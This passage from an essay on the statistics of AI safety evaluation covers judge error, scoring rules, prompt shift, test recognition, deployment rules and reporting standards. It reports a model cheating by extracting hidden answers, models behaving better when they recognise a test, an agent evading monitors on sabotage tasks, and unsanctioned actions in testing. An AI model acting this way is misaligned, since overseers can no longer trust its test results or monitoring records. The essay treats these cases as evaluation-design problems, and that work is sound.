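A Bayesian model puts priors on the true harm rate p and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and human-labelled outputs update the priors for the judge. The posterior for p then includes uncertainty about the judge and, unlike the Rogan-Gladen estimate, can't go below zero.

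Suppose the judge flags 109 of 10,000 outputs. For simplicity, we fix its sensitivity at 90%. We estimate its specificity from a uniform prior and an earlier evaluation in which it wrongly flagged ten of 1,000 harmless outputs. The table compares the resulting 95% upper limit on the harm rate with the limit evaluators would get if they had perfect labels and found ten harmful outputs.

| Prior for the harm rate | Upper limit before the test | After 109 flags from this judge | After 10 correctly labelled harms |
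|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | about 0.6% | 0.17% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.30% | about 0.27% | 0.15% |

The two priors give nearly the same answer when the labels are perfect, but with this judge their answers differ by more than a factor of two. The second prior's upper limit is almost the same as it was before the data. The 10,000 outputs fit a harm rate of 0.1% with the usual number of false alarms about as well as a harm rate of 0.3% with slightly fewer false alarms.

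### The same runs under three scoring rules

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for which outcomes to count. In June, METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

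| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first interval excludes the estimates under both of the other rules. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. These figures measure capability, but a harm rate can be just as sensitive to the choice of rule. If 3 of 520 runs end in clear harm and 20 are borderline, the rate is 0.6% if the borderline runs are not counted as harm and 4.4% if they are.

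A prior is little help in deciding how to treat borderline runs, because the right treatment depends on what evaluators want to know. A prior is more useful for sensitivity, which has a true value that they could discover. The rates of 0.6% and 4.4% answer different questions, and their average would answer neither, so it is better to publish both.

### A clean test on the wrong prompts

As noted earlier, a benchmark's harm rate isn't the rate in use, so even a benchmark that finds no harm can't rule out a high rate of harm in real conversations. Kaur gives a short proof. Suppose the model always produces harm on a certain set of prompts and never does elsewhere. If that set makes up one in a million test prompts and 99% of real ones, the model will almost certainly pass 520 trials and then cause harm in 99% of real conversations.

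What excludes it is an assumption that links P to Q. For example, evaluators might assume that no kind of prompt is more than W times as common in use as in the test. Then

harm rate in use ≤ W × harm rate in the test

Let W be the largest factor by which any kind of request is more common in use than in the benchmark. After 520 trials with no harmful response, the upper limit on the harm rate in use is 5.7% if W = 10. At W = 175 the limit exceeds 100%, so the test result no longer constrains the rate. If the benchmark leaves out a kind of request that occurs in use, W is not finite.

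Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries sent to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 when compared by their words and 0.19 when compared by a neural network's representation of their meaning. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

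This shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, which nobody designed them to do. Kaur cautions that they could still resemble real attacks, which matter most for catastrophic harm, and that no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. We also can't convert an average similarity into a value of W, because W depends on the kind of prompt that the test covers worst.

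### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell that someone is testing them. Suppose a model recognises a share a of test runs and always behaves well in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in use. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate in use, so rate in use = measured rate / (1 − a)

If a is 50%, the true rate is twice the measured rate, and if a is 90%, it is ten times the measured rate. For 520 clean trials, the upper limit rises from 0.57% to 1.15% or 5.7%, respectively. Recognition has the same effect as a judge with a sensitivity of 1 − a, except that relabelling the outputs can't correct it, because the outputs really are harmless.

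Evaluators therefore need to know a, and the available measurements disagree. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results that AISI obtained for two Anthropic models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

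Awareness more than tripled between versions by the first measure and fell by about four fifths by the second. Using these measures as estimates of *a* for Opus 4.6 would raise its measured harm rate by 83% or by 2%. Neither measure matches *a* exactly, because a question about testing may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the task, and a model that recognises a test may not mention it.

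Looking inside the model hasn't settled the matter. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models could be used to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. But the models showed signs of awareness in only 0.17% to 6.1% of their outputs, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs those were.

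Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to label each response and checked the detection methods against these labels. None of the methods was reliable. Before this training, 14% of the model's responses to HarmBench expressed suspicion of a test, but so did 9.5% of its responses to real user chats, so counting such remarks also produces false alarms.

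The formula also assumes that the model never does harm in runs it recognises as tests, which is probably too pessimistic. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared responses with and without a sentence noting a test. In its cleanest comparison, a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, and one about a capability test raised them by a non-significant 0.8. According to the system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. Anthropic again reports behavioural effects that appear modest for the later Opus 4.8.

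If a model recognises a fraction a of runs as tests, and its harm rate in those runs is r times its rate in the others, the harm rate in use is the measured rate divided by 1 − a(1 − r). With a = 45.5%, this raises the measured rate by 29% if r = 0.5 and by 83% if r = 0. Estimating a and r requires information beyond the test results.

### Bounds and priors when the data can't settle the bias

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values predict exactly the same data. A measured rate of 1% could come from a model with a 1% harm rate that never recognises tests, or from one with a 5% harm rate that recognises 80% of them and behaves safely in those. Both predict the same results, so running more trials cannot distinguish them.

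A frequentist can state a range for the bias and report the widest interval that range allows. If evaluators assume that a is at most 50%, the upper limit after 520 clean trials is 1.15%, with at least 95% coverage for every a in that range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related way to handle a judge's errors, in which the analyst assumes limits on how bad the judge can be.

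A Bayesian gives the bias a prior and averages over it. If a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 50%, and the harm rate has a uniform prior, the upper limit is about 0.85%. This is lower than the frequentist limit because the prior gives weight to the more favourable values of a. If a is really 50%, a model with a harm rate just above 0.85% would pass all 520 trials about 11% of the time, more than twice the 5% expected from a 95% limit.

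Bounds become very loose when several biases combine. If the judge's sensitivity is at least 80%, a is at most 50% and W is at most 3, the three corrections multiply in the worst case, and 0.57% becomes 4.3%. A Bayesian can assign a low probability to all three being at their worst together, but this usually means assuming that the biases are independent, which the test can't check either. A model that is good at recognising tests, for example, may also be good at writing harmful answers that the judge misses.

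More data don't rescue the Bayesian. Suppose a million independent trials give a measured rate of 1%, so that sampling error is negligible. Two evaluators use the same prior for the harm rate, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, but disagree about a:

| Prior for a | 95% credible interval for the rate in use | Posterior for a |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 20% | 1.0% to 1.2% | Uniform from 0% to 20% |
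| Uniform from 50% to 90% | 2.0% to 9.1% | Uniform from 50% to 90% |

The posterior for a is the same as its prior. Both evaluators have updated correctly, yet their intervals don't overlap, and another million trials would not change them. A different prior for the harm rate could shift the posterior for a somewhat, but that shift would also come from the prior. A reader who sees only "2.0% to 9.1%, from a million trials" could easily mistake the interval for a measurement.

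Resolving the disagreement requires data from outside the tests. Suppose the evaluators check 2,000 real requests of the same kind as the test prompts, where the model has no test to recognise, and find 60 harmful responses. The Wilson interval for the harm rate is 2.3% to 3.8%. If the model never responds harmfully when it recognises a test, the 1% rate measured in tests implies that *a*, the share of test runs it recognises, is between about 57% and 74%. This is entirely outside the range the first evaluator believed.

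## How should the uncertainty enter a decision to deploy?

A developer has to rely on test results when deciding whether to deploy a model, because data from real use exist only after release. We return to the 520 AdvBench trials with no harmful output, and assume for now that the trials are independent and the judge makes no errors.

### Two rules for one clean test

The simplest rule is to deploy if the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is below a tolerated rate. If the developer tolerates 1%, the clean result passes, because its upper limit is 0.57%. One harmful output in 520 would also pass, with a limit of 0.91%, but two would not. We can therefore calculate how often this upper-limit rule approves a model:

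| True harm rate | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% |
| 0.5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

The rule limits the chance of approving a model with a harm rate of 1% or more. It doesn't limit the chance of holding back a model with a lower rate, and it holds back a model with a rate of 0.5% 73% of the time. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. Under this rule, that judgment can enter only through the choice of 1% and 95%, and developers can choose those numbers without saying how bad they consider each error.

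The alternative is to deploy if the expected loss is lower than the expected loss from waiting. Kaur works this out for two hypotheses, an unsafe model and an acceptable one. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model, measured in units of the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one:

expected loss from deploying = P(unsafe | results) × L

expected loss from waiting = P(acceptable | results) × 1

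Deploying is better when the posterior odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the results must satisfy

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If a wrong deployment is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, deployment is justified only if the likelihood ratio of "unsafe" to "safe" is 0.01 or lower.

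If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%, the 520 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of 0.073 and a 6.8% probability that the model is unsafe. The expected loss is 6.8 from deploying and 0.93 from waiting, so the developer should wait, even though the same model passed under the upper-limit rule. By Kaur's sample-size formula, deploying would require 915 clean trials.

The rules disagree because the upper-limit rule depends only on how rarely a bad model would do this well. A model with a 1% harm rate would pass all 520 trials 0.5% of the time, but a model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would do so only 7.4% of the time, so the clean result is surprising under both hypotheses. If "acceptable" means 0.1% instead, an acceptable model passes 59% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.009, and the expected-loss rule also permits deployment.

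The decision also depends on the prior and on L. The table again compares 1% with 0.5%, for which the clean result gives a ratio of 0.073.

| Prior chance that the model is unsafe | L | Ratio needed | Decision after 520 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.1 | Deploy |
| 50% | 100 | 0.01 | Wait |
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 | Deploy |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.009 | Wait |

For rarer harm, the test may not affect the decision. If the hypothesized harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result gives a ratio of 0.77. With L = 100, it changes the decision only for a developer whose prior probability of an unsafe model was between 0.99% and 1.28%. A developer with a lower prior would have deployed without the test, and one with a higher prior should wait despite the clean result.

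Someone has to choose L, and the two kinds of loss often fall on different people. A delay mostly hurts the developer, while harmful outputs may hurt users or strangers. A developer that counts only its own losses will use a lower L than a regulator would, so the two can reach different decisions from the same posterior. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria before the test, which would at least stop a developer from adjusting L to suit the result.

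### Predicting the next million uses

Considering only two exact hypotheses is a simplification. Ideally, a developer would predict how much harm the model will do in use. The plug-in method treats the estimated harm rate as the true rate. If a test finds no harm, the estimate is zero, so the method predicts that the model will never cause harm, however many people use it.

A Bayesian instead averages the prediction over the posterior. With a uniform prior, this average gives the earlier formula for the chance that the next m trials are all harmless:

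∫ (1 − θ)ᵐ × 521(1 − θ)⁵²⁰ dθ = 521/(521 + m)

This is about 50% for another 520 uses and 0.05% for another million. The table compares it with the results from other priors. The prior in the last row puts 1% probability on a harm rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 99% uniformly.

| Basis for the prediction | Next 520 uses all harmless | Next million all harmless | Expected harmful outputs in a million |
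|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate of zero | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Uniform prior | 50% | 0.05% | 1,916 |
| Jeffreys prior | 71% | 2.3% | 960 |
| Beta(1, 999) prior | 74% | 0.15% | 658 |
| 1% on zero, 99% uniform | 92% | 84% | 306 |

Moving 1% of the prior probability raises the chance of a million harmless uses from 0.05% to 84%. We can't use the 520 trials to decide which of these figures to believe. A model with a harm rate of one in 100,000 would pass them 99.5% of the time, and one with a rate of one in ten million would pass 99.995% of the time, so passing barely changes the relative probability of the two rates. Yet the chance of a million harmless uses is about 0.005% at the first rate and 90% at the second.

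Frequentists can make predictions too, without a prior, if future uses are the same kind of trial as the test. Suppose a test of 520 trials produces no harmful outputs, and 520 uses follow. If five of the 1,040 outputs were harmful, the chance that all five would fall in the second half is about 3%. For four, it is about 6%. The 95% upper prediction limit for the next 520 uses is therefore four harmful outputs. For the next million uses, it is about 5,700. This limit is valid but very loose, and it doesn't give the probability that all million uses will be harmless.

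The prediction a developer needs depends on the kind of harm. If harm adds up output by output, the expected number of harmful outputs is enough to calculate the expected loss, and that number varies by a factor of six across the priors in the table. If a single harmful output would be a catastrophe, the developer needs the probability that there are none, which varies by a factor of more than a thousand across the same priors.

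### Releasing the model in stages

A developer can also deploy to a few users, monitor what happens, and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a version that Bishop and colleagues proposed for autonomous vehicles. Each stage depends on a conservative lower bound on the chance that the vehicles will operate without failure for a limited future period. Early stages limit the risk, and safe operation then supports predictions over longer periods.

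With the uniform prior, a developer who wants at least a 90% chance that each stage is harmless can allow 57 uses in the first stage after the 520 clean trials. As long as no harm occurs, each later stage can be about 11% larger than the one before. Reaching a million uses takes about 72 stages, and the chance that all of them are harmless is only 0.05%.

Staging therefore reduces the number of harmful outputs before the developer finds out, but it doesn't make the model safer. At a harm rate of 0.1%, releasing the model for a million uses at once would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs. If a monitor caught every harmful output immediately and the developer stopped at the first, there would be only one. If the monitor caught only a fifth of them, there would be five on average by the first alarm.

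Staged deployment also gives better evidence than more test prompts would, because the requests come from real users and there is no artificial test for the model to detect. After 10,000 monitored uses without harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.03%, or 0.06% if the monitor catches only half of all harmful outputs. But early users may differ from later ones, especially if attackers arrive late, and staging does not protect against a harm that would be unacceptable even once.

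OpenAI took a similar approach inside the company with GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI restricted deployment at first, then made the model more widely available to its staff as a coding agent. Monitors checked the agent's full record of actions and reasoning and could alert people to stop it. The card also reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI asked it to perform certain sabotage tasks. A monitoring record with few or no alerts is weaker evidence about a model that can do this. A March 2026 NIST report covers the challenges of monitoring deployed systems, and its abstract describes a growing need for such monitoring.

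### What developers and evaluators publish

Outsiders cannot do any of these calculations without the underlying counts. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. That result must be the Claude 2 figure of 4 prompts in 328, since that model card is among the nine. None of the nine reported the dependence between trials. These findings are a rough indication for now, because Kaur describes the review in a single sentence and promises the full audit separately.

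*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 reported results were point estimates with no measure of variability. According to NIST, some presentations of benchmark results also omit error bars.

The Astra card does better than that on several points. For a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI gives the share of attacks that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI also warns that performance on these prompts doesn't represent real traffic, because attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models. A correction six days after publication added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

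The trial unit differs between parts of the card. For prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), OpenAI averages the model's success rate in resisting attacks over individual queries, and reports a rise from 96.23% to 99.79%. For attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if the model withstands every attack within a given budget. The two rates can differ greatly for the same model. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 100 queries would succeed at least once 19% of the time.

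Readers also need the number of queries to judge the 99.79%. If it came from 21 failures in 10,000, the Wilson interval for the failure rate would be 0.14% to 0.32%. If it came from 2 in 950, the interval would be 0.06% to 0.76%. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of that comparison depends on the number of flags, not the number of tasks. If each model had the same number of independent tasks, 10 flags against 20 would give an interval for the ratio of 0.2 to 1.1, while 200 against 400 would give 0.42 to 0.59.

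In the summary of its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "high harmless response rates" on single harmful requests. Two rates can both be called high even when the harm rates differ by a large factor. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84%, which is 1.4 percentage points below that of Opus 4.6. The harm rate therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8% for Opus 4.6 to 2.2% for Mythos Preview. With 300 independent responses per model, the 1.4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, and with 10,000 the margin would be about 0.3 points.

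A model's name may also fail to identify what the evaluators tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are one model released with two levels of safeguards. A harm rate measured under one level of safeguards is therefore not the harm rate under the other.

AISI's incident report gives exact counts of both affected runs and unsanctioned actions, but press accounts can still make the two easy to confuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) puts the 122 runs next to the 19 actions, and a reader who divided 19 by 122 would get 15.6% instead of 8.2%, the share of runs affected.

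Sources differ on whether the 122 attempts covered one challenge or two. In its public account, AISI writes that it ran "this challenge 122 times", whereas the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), counts 122 attempts on two challenges. If each challenge had 61 attempts and all ten affected runs came from one of them, the rates would be 16% and zero. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* also notes that neither model is commercially available in the configuration that AISI tested, so 8.2% isn't an estimate for the public versions.

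### What the draft standards ask for

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the accompanying notice, invited comments until 31 March. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that in the draft NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, and to avoid claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope.

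The choice between the two matters when harm is rare, because an evaluator who used the standard error could comply by reporting "0% ± 0%" after a test that found no harm.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes more of the statistical guidance. The draft separates variation among a model's outputs from variation among test items, and suggests that evaluators consider reporting item-level results as well as totals. It treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The four Princeton researchers, who had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want NIST to go further and make several runs of every task a basic requirement. They use five in their own work. They also want evaluators to report how much each task's outcome varies between runs, because one agent may always fail the same tasks, which developers can then fix, while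 another with the same average fails unpredictably.

When a test finds some harm, readers could also use per-task results to estimate the correlation within prompts, which none of the nine disclosures in Kaur's review reported.

Researchers at Princeton University also ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. The expected-loss rule requires this information. Suppose 0.2% of outputs cause a minor harm with a loss of 1, and 0.001% cause a severe harm with a loss of 10,000. The severe harm accounts for 98% of the expected loss but raises the combined harm rate only from 0.2% to 0.201%.

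International guidance doesn't yet fill the gap for safety testing. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft and advises evaluators to consider statistical power and check automated scoring against human judgements. But it excludes the parts that matter most for a measured harm rate: red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results.

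### What a reader needs to recompute the result

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each harm category, including the event count, the trial unit, the correlation within clusters, and the loss ratio and prior odds behind the decision. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Evaluators should instead report the interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a model of the clustering.

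Readers can calculate several of the 22 fields from the others, so a shorter list is enough to recompute the error bar. With it, a frequentist can choose another interval or another correction for clusters, and a Bayesian can substitute another prior:

- The model version, settings and safeguards tested, the source of the prompts, the scoring rule, and the population to which the rate is meant to apply.
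- The trial unit, the exact number of trials and the exact number of harmful outcomes, separately for each type and severity of harm.
- The number of outputs and harmful outputs for each prompt, with a label showing which prompts or runs belong to the same family, campaign or group of communicating agents.
- The number of outputs that people checked, how the evaluators selected them, and how often the judge was right and wrong on harmful and harmless ones.
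- The plan for choosing prompts and stopping, with every category tested, including those left out of the headline result.
- The interval method and confidence level, or the prior and the evidence for it.
- For a deployment decision, the tolerated rate and confidence level, or the loss ratio and prior odds, with the date on which the developer fixed them.
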